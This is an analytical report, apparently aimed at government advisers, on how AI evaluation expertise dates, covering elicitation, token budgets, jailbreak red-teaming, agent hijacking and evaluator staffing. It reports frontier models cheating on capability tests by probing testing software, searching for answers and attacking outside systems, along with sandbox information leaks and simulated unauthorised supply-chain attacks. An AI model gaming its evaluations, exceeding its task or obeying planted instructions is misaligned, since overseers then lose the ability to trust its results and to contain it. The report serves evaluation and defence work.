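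Todd expected faster progress than most people but still underestimated it. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The researchers who build these systems also underestimated progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 and that it had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

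Todd is assessing a debate in which he has taken a side, since he had published a case for expecting very capable AI by 2030. He does report forecasts that held up, including his own expectation that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Some of the misses are also too large for his choice of examples to explain.

Working close to the research does not prevent such errors. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best measured model then had a horizon of around five hours. Within weeks a new model was measured at about 12 hours, though that estimate was extremely uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In early March Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The later figure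 of 27 hours makes the forecast look quite good, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. Cotra realized sooner than most people that her forecast might be wrong, but she could not yet tell by how much.

### Capability growth is not knowledge decay

A specialist's knowledge loses value more slowly than these doubling times would imply if they were treated as half-lives. If model capabilities double every 4.7 months and her knowledge lost half its value in the same time, a specialist who spent three years away from hands-on work would keep about 0.5% of it. But she would still know how to design an experiment, how to read code and why a refusal is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

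A specialist who knows a steady trend can update an old figure without using a model. Suppose she learned in March 2025 that the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and that it doubled every seven months. Twenty months later, she would estimate a horizon of about seven hours. The measured figure was up to 27 hours, so she would be off by a factor of four, while a colleague who remembered only the one-hour figure would be off by a factor of 27. Her knowledge kept much more of its value because it included a rate of change.

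Corrections like hers fail when the field changes qualitatively. Extrapolating from the scores of 2023 chatbots would not have shown that testers needed to build a scaffold or search an agent's logs for cheating. Conversely, models might improve tenfold on familiar tasks while every test method and threat stayed the same. An estimate of obsolescence should therefore give more weight to how many beliefs and methods stopped working than to how fast scores rose.

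The curve is also an uneven scale of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

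An adviser who follows the benchmarks too closely can err in the other direction, by overestimating what AI can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on work inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from conversion, because the estimates were extrapolated from a different index. Even so, the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also suggest caution. None of the six models tested on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A specialist who knows the latest benchmark results but has never used the models could easily overstate their abilities to a minister.

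### Whether foundations and judgement are enough

If found的al knowledge and research judgement keep their value, a government could hire good scientists and let them pick up current facts as they go. Todd's account of his own mistakes gives this view some support. He had assumed progress would settle halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it. He had also not fully appreciated that a rise in test scores from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He corrected both errors by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. Neither correction needed inside information, and a good statistician might have caught the second error in 2015.

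Models also still have poor research judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, a large part of a government tester's job, and its researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning needs a quick and reliable way to check answers, and nobody has one for judging whether a research idea is good. People's advantage here may not last, since Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

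Todd's comparison of forecasters also contains the best evidence against relying on general ability. Superforecasters are about as good at weighing evidence as anyone, yet they did worse than AI experts, who did worse than the people running AI companies, so accuracy rose with closeness to the work. The company leaders' accuracy may not reflect better knowledge, because they have commercial reasons to predict rapid progress and would have looked accurate in any period when progress was rapid. But knowledge of the field probably explains why AI experts beat the superforecasters.

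The pace of progress has also changed, so a specialist who remembers only the earlier trend will need to relearn it. METR examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main conclusion that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

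A government scientist outside the company cannot fully check that conclusion, however good her foundations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Much of the evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic who had seen it remained unsure how to put it together. METR's staff needed both access to the evidence and the kind of judgement that takes years to acquire.

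## How outdated testing methods understate what a model can do

A tester who gives a model a clumsy prompt, a broken tool or too little time will record a failure, and readers will probably blame the model. Careful elicitation guards against this. It involves choosing a prompt, giving the model tools and a scaffold, setting a token limit, deciding how many attempts to allow, training the model further if the developer permits it, and scoring the results. Good practice at almost every step has changed since 2023.

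### Gains without retraining

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed ways to improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use a web browser or showing it a few solved examples. The original experiments used different tests, so the review converted each improvement into a common unit:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

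Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from a technique for improving a trained model as C′/C, where C is the computing power used to train the model and C′ is what it would take to train a model that did equally well without the technique. Most of the gains were above 5 and some were above 20, while any extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training. These are rough estimates, because the researchers ran no experiments of their own. They suggested a safety buffer, meaning protective measures should start before a model's measured ability reaches a dangerous level, in case somebody improves the model after its release.

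Developers have since built some of these techniques into the models. In the 2023 review, encouraging a model to think step by step produced a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks. Reasoning models do this unprompted, and Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates a gain of roughly 10 from early ones on three science and mathematics tests. A specialist who learned the 2023 list would still know that a finished model can improve a great deal, but would often be wrong about how to improve it.

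### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

An out-of-date tester may still add "think step by step" to every prompt, but *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) cites research in which such prompts significantly lowered reasoning models' performance on various cognitive psychology tasks. How long the model thinks now matters more. In an example from the same guide, ChatGPT-5 miscounted some references after thinking for less than five seconds, then counted them correctly in a new conversation after about 400 seconds. A tester who left the reasoning setting on its default could have recorded either result.

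Papers that test reasoning models often don't report whether reasoning was switched on. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models and found that only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models reported this setting. The median paper also tested a model that trailed the best one available at the time by about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. That estimate may be too high, since most papers don't report when the tests were run. Among the 746 papers that did and could be scored, the lag was about a third as large. Even so, an adviser who reads the literature instead of using the models can pick up outdated methods from it.

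Scaffolds have changed too, partly because agents now work for much longer. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long run will exceed that limit. AISI's recent tests therefore use compaction, in which the model writes a summary that replaces the earlier steps. A tester with an old scaffold might see the agent lose track of its work and conclude that it cannot plan.

Some failures are spurious, meaning that they come from the test setup rather than the model's limits. METR (2024) advised testers to fix or discount these. It advised them to try to reduce real failures on practice tasks but leave them alone in the final test. A newer source of spurious failures is the company hosting the model, which may serve a weakened version, such as one with its parameters rounded to save memory. To catch this, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026),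 a guide from a testing network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends comparing a few early results with the developer's published scores.

### The token limit

A low token limit used to do little harm in cyber testing. Models tended to lose track of the task or fail to recover from a mistake, so a bigger budget mostly just added cost. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, this began to change with the models of November 2025. Recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Within months, a limit that had been a sensible way to save money was making testers underestimate what models could do. Testers who kept the old limit would not have noticed, because their runs ended before the extra successes could happen.

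AISI followed this up with a larger study in the summer of 2026. AISI's *More compute, more capability* summarises it, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details. The main experiment used three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). Each model did ten runs of every task in five benchmarks. In half of the runs it was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other half only that the answer had been saved. It could keep submitting answers until it ran out of tokens or started repeating itself, and runs with feedback also stopped at the first fully correct answer.

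| Benchmark | Usual budget, at its highest (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

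The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The software gains are small because the most generous testers already allow large token budgets. AISI's summary reports a larger gain, about 25% on software tasks between 1 million and 10 million tokens, but most of that range lies below the highest budgets in common use. The larger figure therefore matters more to testers who still use small limits than to those who have raised them. On HealthBench, extra tokens barely improved any model's score. AISI thinks they help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

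For cybersecurity, AISI used existing data on ten of the study's twelve models attempting 71 small hacking challenges, and on five attempting The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range that would take an expert about 20 hours. The limits were 50 million tokens per challenge and 100 million for the range. About 8% of the challenges were solved only with more than 10 million tokens, and no model completed the range with a budget below 30 million tokens.

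An agent needs more tokens for tasks that would take a person longer. AISI estimates that the number of tokens grows as the person's time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task ten times as long takes five to ten times as many tokens. A low token limit that is the same for every task therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these tasks largely determine a model's time horizon.

AISI measured time horizons on its hacking challenges with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, which its earlier estimates had used, and with a limit of 50 million. At an 80% success rate, the best models' horizon was about 2 hours at the lower limit and about 14 hours at the higher one. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically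 underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 67 to 91 days at the lower limit and 40 to 50 at the higher. Over 180 days, doubling every 80 days multiplies the horizon by about 5, while doubling every 45 days multiplies it by 16.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. AISI had few very long tasks when it made its February estimate, so a 14-hour horizon is probably near the limit of what its tasks can measure. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. But an official who planned around the February doubling time was relying on a number that depended partly on AISI's choice of budget.

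AISI now tests models at several token budgets and reports how success changes between them, as the AI researcher Noam Brown also recommends in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by finding where extra tokens stop bringing harder tasks within reach. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI-risk non-profit MIRI, found that performance eventually levelled off for models from every period it examined. But on the hacking challenges, all ten of AISI's models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so that point may be hard to find.

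A single test run is fairly inexpensive. In the March study, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. The expense comes from repeating such runs across many tasks. Returns also diminish, since each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, or about five points per doubling.

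### Repeated attempts

A tester who runs each task once can badly underestimate what a persistent user would get. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 65%. At $10 a run, the ten attempts would cost $100.

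The formula is useful only if somebody can recognise a success. A hacker knows when he has got into a network, but someone with ten laboratory procedures, one of which works, may not be able to tell which. If he picks one at random, his chance of success is still 10%.

Attempts are also less independent than the formula assumes. An average success rate of 10% could mean that the model has a 10% chance of solving each task, or that it always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest. In the second case, more attempts don't help. Real benchmarks fall somewhere in between. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs with the same total budget, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%.

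Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget across several attempts, and on FrontierMath three of the newest did better with a single long run. A tester used to older models might split the budget too finely and miss what a newer model could do in one long run. At much larger budgets, restarting may become worthwhile again. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with up to 100 million tokens, and at the largest budgets all four gained less from longer runs than they would have from independent attempts.

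### Further training and AISI's protocol

Prompts and tools cannot always bring out an ability that a model has. Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Elicitation Game*, using models whose abilities had been deliberately hidden. Prompting recovered the hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning, a short period of further training, recovered them on a programming task. A tester who has tried dozens of prompts may therefore be too confident that a model lacks an ability. Fine-tuning requires access to the model's parameters or the developer's help, which government testers often don't have. Testers who can't fine-tune a model should say so in their results.

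AISI began to standardise its practice in 2025. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published that July, introduces a checklist for its researchers. Before an experiment, they choose a baseline and a type of analysis and run a small pilot. Next, they fix obvious failures, make sure the model is using its tools properly and work through the prompting techniques that might help. Afterwards, they report what failed as well as what worked, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. AISI describes elicitation as partly a craft and treats the more intuitive parts of its advice as provisional.

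Some of the post's advice dated quickly. It lists step-by-step reasoning among the prompting techniques to try. Its examples of elicitation techniques don't include a larger token limit, which AISI's own research showed eight months later to be very important. The advice about baselines, pilots and recording failures has aged much better.

### Scoring when models cheat

In a typical AISI hacking challenge, the model has to find a "flag", a hidden string of letters and numbers, and a program checks whether it is correct. Testers could trust that check when solving the task was the only realistic way to get the flag, but they no longer can because models sometimes cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that five frontier models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task and probed the testing software for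 the answer. Constantin gives the cheating rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. More capable models did not consistently cheat more.

Many of these attempts to cheat would have failed. AISI reads transcripts by hand before publishing its capability results and knows of no published result that cheating inflated. In the most alarming attempt, on a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems and set off a security alert.

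Testers cannot rely on asking the models about cheating, because the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Reading their written reasoning is not enough either. It often did not mention the cheating, and some models reasoned about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI used another AI model to search the records, refined it to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples that people had found. It still misses some cases, so the true rates may be higher.

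CAISI, the American centre, had found the same problem in its old records. In late 2025, its researchers Hamin and Edelman reported that models cheated successfully in well under 1% of runs on two public benchmarks, but in at least 4.8% on an internal one, where models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. Hamin and Edelman recommend stating the rules clearly in each task, closing loopholes and reviewing transcripts.

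Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is, but counting every cheating attempt as a failure can understate what the model can do. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it estimated a 50% time horizon of about 11 hours with cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. Leaving those runs out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The strict method gives no credit for a task the model cheated on but could have solved honestly, so even the lowest estimate could be wrong in either direction. METR considered none of the figures robust and judged the model partly from other benchmarks and the long-term trend. Testers who once just recorded a score now have to examine the runs behind it, and may still be unable to give a useful number.

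### When elicitation overstates the danger

Testers can also put so much effort into raising a model's score that it no longer reflects what ordinary users or attackers would get. The simplest way to make this mistake is to try many prompts on the same questions and report the best score, which is partly luck. NAAIMES calls failing to separate the questions used for tuning from those used for the final test one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Following AISI's protocol, it recommends using two to five questions for exploration, most of the rest for tuning, and 20 to 30% for a final test that nobody looks at beforehand.

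Generous scoring has a similar effect. McFadyen and colleagues credited a model with its best answer, even if it later replaced that answer with a worse one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, trying again added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, but only 9 when it wasn't. A hacker gets this feedback from the computer he is attacking, but someone seeking help with a difficult scientific question usually doesn't.

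An attacker may also have less skill than the testers, and may not get ten tries, because a failed break-in can alert the defenders. AISI's protocol therefore uses elicitation experiments to represent attackers with different levels of skill, knowledge and computing power. Some developers do something similar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company's commitment to match its elicitation to the resources of realistic attackers, but criticises the company for not stating what resources it assumes they have. Without that detail, an official cannot tell whether a high score shows what an amateur could do with the model or only what a state intelligence service could do.

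The most direct way to test what a model can do is to measure what people achieve with it. AISI did this with non-experts who had to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those using frontier models as for those with only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have. Writing a feasible procedure is easier than carrying it out in a laboratory, so this result could overstate the practical danger.

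## How knowledge of attacks and safeguards goes out of date

Knowledge of how to get past a model's safeguards goes out of date partly because developers try to block each method they learn about, whereas most testing methods go out of date as a side effect of progress. Safeguards are the measures a developer takes to stop people misusing a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests and running a second model to detect harmful answers. A jailbreak is a technique that gets past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests.

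Government red teams make knowledge of attacks go out of date faster. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's red team gives its results to the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back. A good red-teamer should therefore expect her best attack to stop working soon after she reports it. Finding it will have given her practice that helps her find the next one, but a colleague who only reads her report will learn mostly about an attack that no longer works.

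Xander Davies, who leads the red team, says in the recorded talk *State of Jailbreaks* that over two years of this work, every advance by the defenders has led his team to develop more sophisticated attacks. Developers also keep giving models new uses, such as reading a person's email, and these create weaknesses that experts didn't have to consider a year earlier.

### From minutes to hours

AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes because an already public attack still worked. The second took more than seven hours, and the red team had to invent a new attack. Anyone who concluded from the first test that public attacks were good enough would have been wrong about a system released six months later.

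| What AISI's red team attacked | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Earlier system, biological requests | 10 minutes |
| System released six months later, biological requests | Over 7 hours |
| One model, biological requests | About 5 hours |
| The same model, other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 (spring 2026), cyber requests | 6 hours |

The fortyfold increase comes from only two systems, and Davies calls expert time a rough measure. It depends on the attackers' skill as well as the safeguards. If the red team improved during those six months, the seven-hour figure understates how much the safeguards improved. A novice would probably need far longer than AISI's experts.

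AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, however long it took. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Safeguards have improved enormously, but experts can still break all of them, and a minister who hears only one of these facts from an adviser will get the wrong idea.

### Why the progress is uneven

The large improvements are mostly limited to the subjects and companies where someone invested in safeguards. As the table shows, one model's safeguards took about five hours to break for biological requests but only about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Davies compares the latest models from different companies and gives times from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Safeguards on open-weight models have improved much less, because anyone who downloads such a model can cheaply remove its refusal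 training and turn off any monitoring.

The problem has so far not shrunk as models have become more capable. When Davies started this work, some people reasonably expected that it would, because models would become clever enough to recognise what an attacker was doing. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). A specialist therefore cannot infer from a model's high test scores that it is hard to misuse, and needs to know what resources its developer has put into defending it and against which requests.

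Public sources are a confusing guide to how well safeguards work. Davies points out that companies' reports can make jailbreaking look very hard while social media posts make it look trivial. Both can be accurate, because the company may have tested biological requests while the person posting tried a kind of request the company had barely guarded against.

Newer results suggest that cyber safeguards now take real effort to break but can still be broken. In spring 2026 AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including long tasks for agents, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked, so its red team's knowledge of the product was already uncertain when it published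 the result.

Before GPT-5.6 launched, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, some within hours. The security company Penligent reports this from the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes its safety tests. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

Expert time may soon stop being a good measure of how hard safeguards are to break, because software now does some of the searching for jailbreaks. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI says it spent more than 700,000 chip-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, the equivalent of running one A100, an older AI chip, for about 80 years. In February 2026, AISI published its own automated technique, which produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a computer can search without an expert present,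 the cost of the search is a better measure of an attacker's difficulty than the hours the expert worked.

### Hijacked agents

Agents brought a kind of attack that hardly mattered for chatbots. An agent may read emails, files and web pages as part of a task, and an attacker may have planted instructions in them. If the agent follows those instructions, the attacker has hijacked it. Knowing how chatbots refuse dangerous questions is little help here, because the user's request is innocent.

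*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which the American centre CAISI first published in January 2025, shows how much the choice of attack matters. CAISI staff used AgentDojo, a public testing framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a workplace chat and a bank. In each test, the agent encounters planted instructions while doing a legitimate task. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

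The agent ran on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, which was among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's existing attacks. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Red-teamers from the American and British institutes then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the office tasks, and tested them on others they had set aside. The strongest new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the red-teamers had not designed them for those settings.

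The 11% figure was correct, and the upgraded model did resist the old attacks much better than its predecessor. But a tester who used only those attacks would have reported about a seventh of the success rate that a determined attacker could reach. Running the old attacks more often would not have revealed the problem, because it would only have given a more precise estimate of how often those attacks succeed.

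Repeating an attack can still change the result. On five malicious tasks, CAISI found that the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. Because the rate stayed well below 100%, some attacks must have hardly ever worked, even when repeated. The average also combines tasks as different as sending a harmless email to a stranger and stealing a user's files, so an official should ask for the result on each task.

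Keeping such a test current takes regular maintenance. CAISI's technical staff spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo and adding tasks for three dangers that its scores had not measured: running an attacker's program, stealing data in bulk and sending fraudulent emails automatically. They frequently got the agent to do all three.

A year later the centre helped analyse a much larger public competition, run by the security company Gray Swan. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models and succeeded at least once against every model. One success in thousands of attempts is an easy standard to meet, and the models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded. By then models were also increasingly resistant to known, unchanging attacks, so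 tests built from such attacks had become less informative.

In the competition, attacks that beat the more robust models were also particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A red-teamer can therefore apply much of what she learns on the best-defended models to others, but she may learn little about how to attack them if she practises only on easy targets.

CAISI describes the hijacking of AI agents as the latest form of a long-standing problem in computer security, in which a system fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. An engineer who learned about this problem decades ago would understand why agents are vulnerable, but she would still have to learn how today's models fail. CAISI itself sought outside help in January 2026, when it publicly asked for information on how to measure and improve the security of agents (CAISI, 2026).

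Red teams' subject matter has also widened. AISI lists five red-team publications from February to mid-September 2025, all about misuse, safeguards or model security. Of the nine that followed by late November 2026, five are mainly about what models do of their own accord, such as cheating or sabotaging research. Two more are about monitors, the systems that watch AI agents for bad behaviour. An expert on misuse safeguards who joined in early 2025 would have had to learn a good deal about both subjects to follow her own team's work.

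### False comfort from old attacks

A test built on a fixed list of attacks becomes easier to pass as developers block those attacks, whether or not the model is safer against others. OpenAI dealt with this before launching GPT-5.4 by replacing its jailbreak benchmark with a harder one, in which the attacker can adapt during a conversation, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). An adviser who tracks these scores over time needs to know when the test changed, or she may mistake a drop caused by the harder test for a decline in the model's safety.

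OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement against the attacks tested, but it would take a new round of red teaming to learn how the model handles an attack devised next month.

The non-profit research group FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques, and used it to send several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, and estimates that finding one this way would cost over $14,000.

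AISI had found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before its launch, so an official who read only FAR.AI's result might wrongly think the model was close to unbreakable. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI had blocked the attacks AISI reported by the time it released the model, and because AISI's experts could invent attacks for this model, while FAR.AI's toolkit recombined existing ones. FAR.AI says that its result does not certify that the model is safe, and that on some models an expert attacker could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

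Old attacks are still worth keeping because one that succeeds is strong evidence that a model is insecure, even though a failed one is only weak evidence that it is secure. Some that worked on the weaker models used components that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes, so a tester who had dropped them as obsolete would have missed an obvious danger. Developers also use old attacks to check that an update has not reopened an old weakness, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra before adding new rounds of automated attacks. Knowledge of attacks on open-weight models stays useful longest, because nobody can patch the copies that people have already downloaded.

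### Securing the test environment

During tests at several organisations in 2026, AI systems entered real outside systems, so evaluators now need to know how to secure test environments. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after its own incident, which arose partly from an outdated judgement. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

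Besides monitoring tests as they run, AISI's staff must now justify giving an agent internet access instead of granting it by default. They must also design each test on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its task. They check more carefully that each task has a legitimate solution, since nearly impossible tasks probably make models more likely to break the rules. These changes took time, and AISI resumed most of its evaluations only around the end of September, about two months after the incident.

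In August 2025 AISI released tools for running agents in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. In April 2026 it reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out which organisation was running it, inferred a staff member's identity and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research activity, despite initial precautions. A sandbox can therefore contain an agent and still reveal a lot of information to it. Three months later AISI described using frontier models to search its research platform for configuration mistakes.

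Much of this is ordinary computer security, which a machine-learning researcher may never have learned. The NCSC helped AISI with it. The researcher can still contribute, because the attacker inside the network is now a model, and she knows better than most network engineers how models behave when a task gets difficult.

Testers can avoid putting anybody at risk by running the agent in a simulation. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), language models simulated the whole scenario, including the results of everything the agent did. The institute found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. But a model might behave differently if it detects the simulation, so testers who use this method also have to learn how to make a simulation convincing.

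## Hiring, turnover and fixed terms

A team can gain new skills like these by learning them on the job or by hiring someone who already has them. Most teams have a limited number of posts and often can't hire until somebody leaves, so some turnover helps them stay current. But turnover also takes away people who know why the team's tests were designed the way they were. DARPA, the US military's research agency, deliberately limits how long its technical managers stay, while other agencies lose people without planning to.

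### A simple model of a team

A specialist scores 100% if she knows everything currently useful in her job, and less as her knowledge goes out of date. A team's score, C, is the average of its members' scores. Obsolescence lowers C, while hiring and learning raise it.

If the team's knowledge has a half-life of h years, obsolescence lowers the average score, C, by d × C a year, where d = ln 2 / h, or about 0.69 / h. Suppose a share q of the staff leave each year and fully current people replace them. Each replacement adds the difference between 100% and the leaver's score, so turnover raises the average by q × (1 − C) a year. Learning closes the remaining gap at a yearly rate l, which adds l × (1 − C) a year. If l is 0.5, for example, staff close about a twenty-fourth of the gap each month.

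The more current a team already is, the less it gains from a new hire or a week of study, and the more it has to lose. Its score therefore settles where gains and losses are equal:

(q + l) × (1 − C) = d × C

Solving for C gives the steady average:

C = (q + l) / (q + l + d)

Without a measured half-life, any numbers used in this formula are only illustrative. With an assumed half-life of two years, d is about 0.35. A team with 20% annual turnover and no learning would settle at about 37%. Adding a learning rate of 0.5 would raise that to about 67%. Reaching 67% through hiring alone would require 70% annual turnover. With a learning rate of 0.5 and no turnover, the team would reach 59%.

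The model's most serious omission is institutional memory. It scores a tester who has run the same cyber range for three years below a newcomer who has never seen it. It also assumes that recruits arrive immediately and with fully current knowledge. If they arrived with a score of 80%, the 67% average would fall to 63%. However, an average understates how much colleagues can help each other, since one person who knows that models cheat on tests can quickly tell the other nine.

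### Pay and departures at AISI

Britain's AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. If it lost 20% of those staff each year, it would need about 20 technical recruits a year to stay the same size. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

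Most of AISI's offers to technical recruits are between £65,000 and £145,000. AISI pays a base salary plus a "technical allowance" because civil service pay scales would not otherwise reach these amounts. At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base, so it adds about £21,600, or 15% of the full salary.

A hundred people at the top salary would cost £14.5 million, less than a quarter of AISI's yearly funding. Budget alone does not explain the salary ceiling, and more money will not necessarily raise it. Many of the staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and The Star reports that some call their time at AISI a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. If so, AISI gets people with very current knowledge but has to keep replacing them.

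AISI also competes with non-profits for staff. Researchers from its Alignment Team and from Timaeus, another research group, are starting a large non-profit called Resolution to work on making advanced AI reliably do what people intend. In *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution promises pay well above what non-profits and universities normally offer, though without company shares. The grant, from a philanthropic funder, is nearly twice AISI's yearly funding. The researchers leaving AISI may still publish work it can use, but AISI can no longer assign them to a test.

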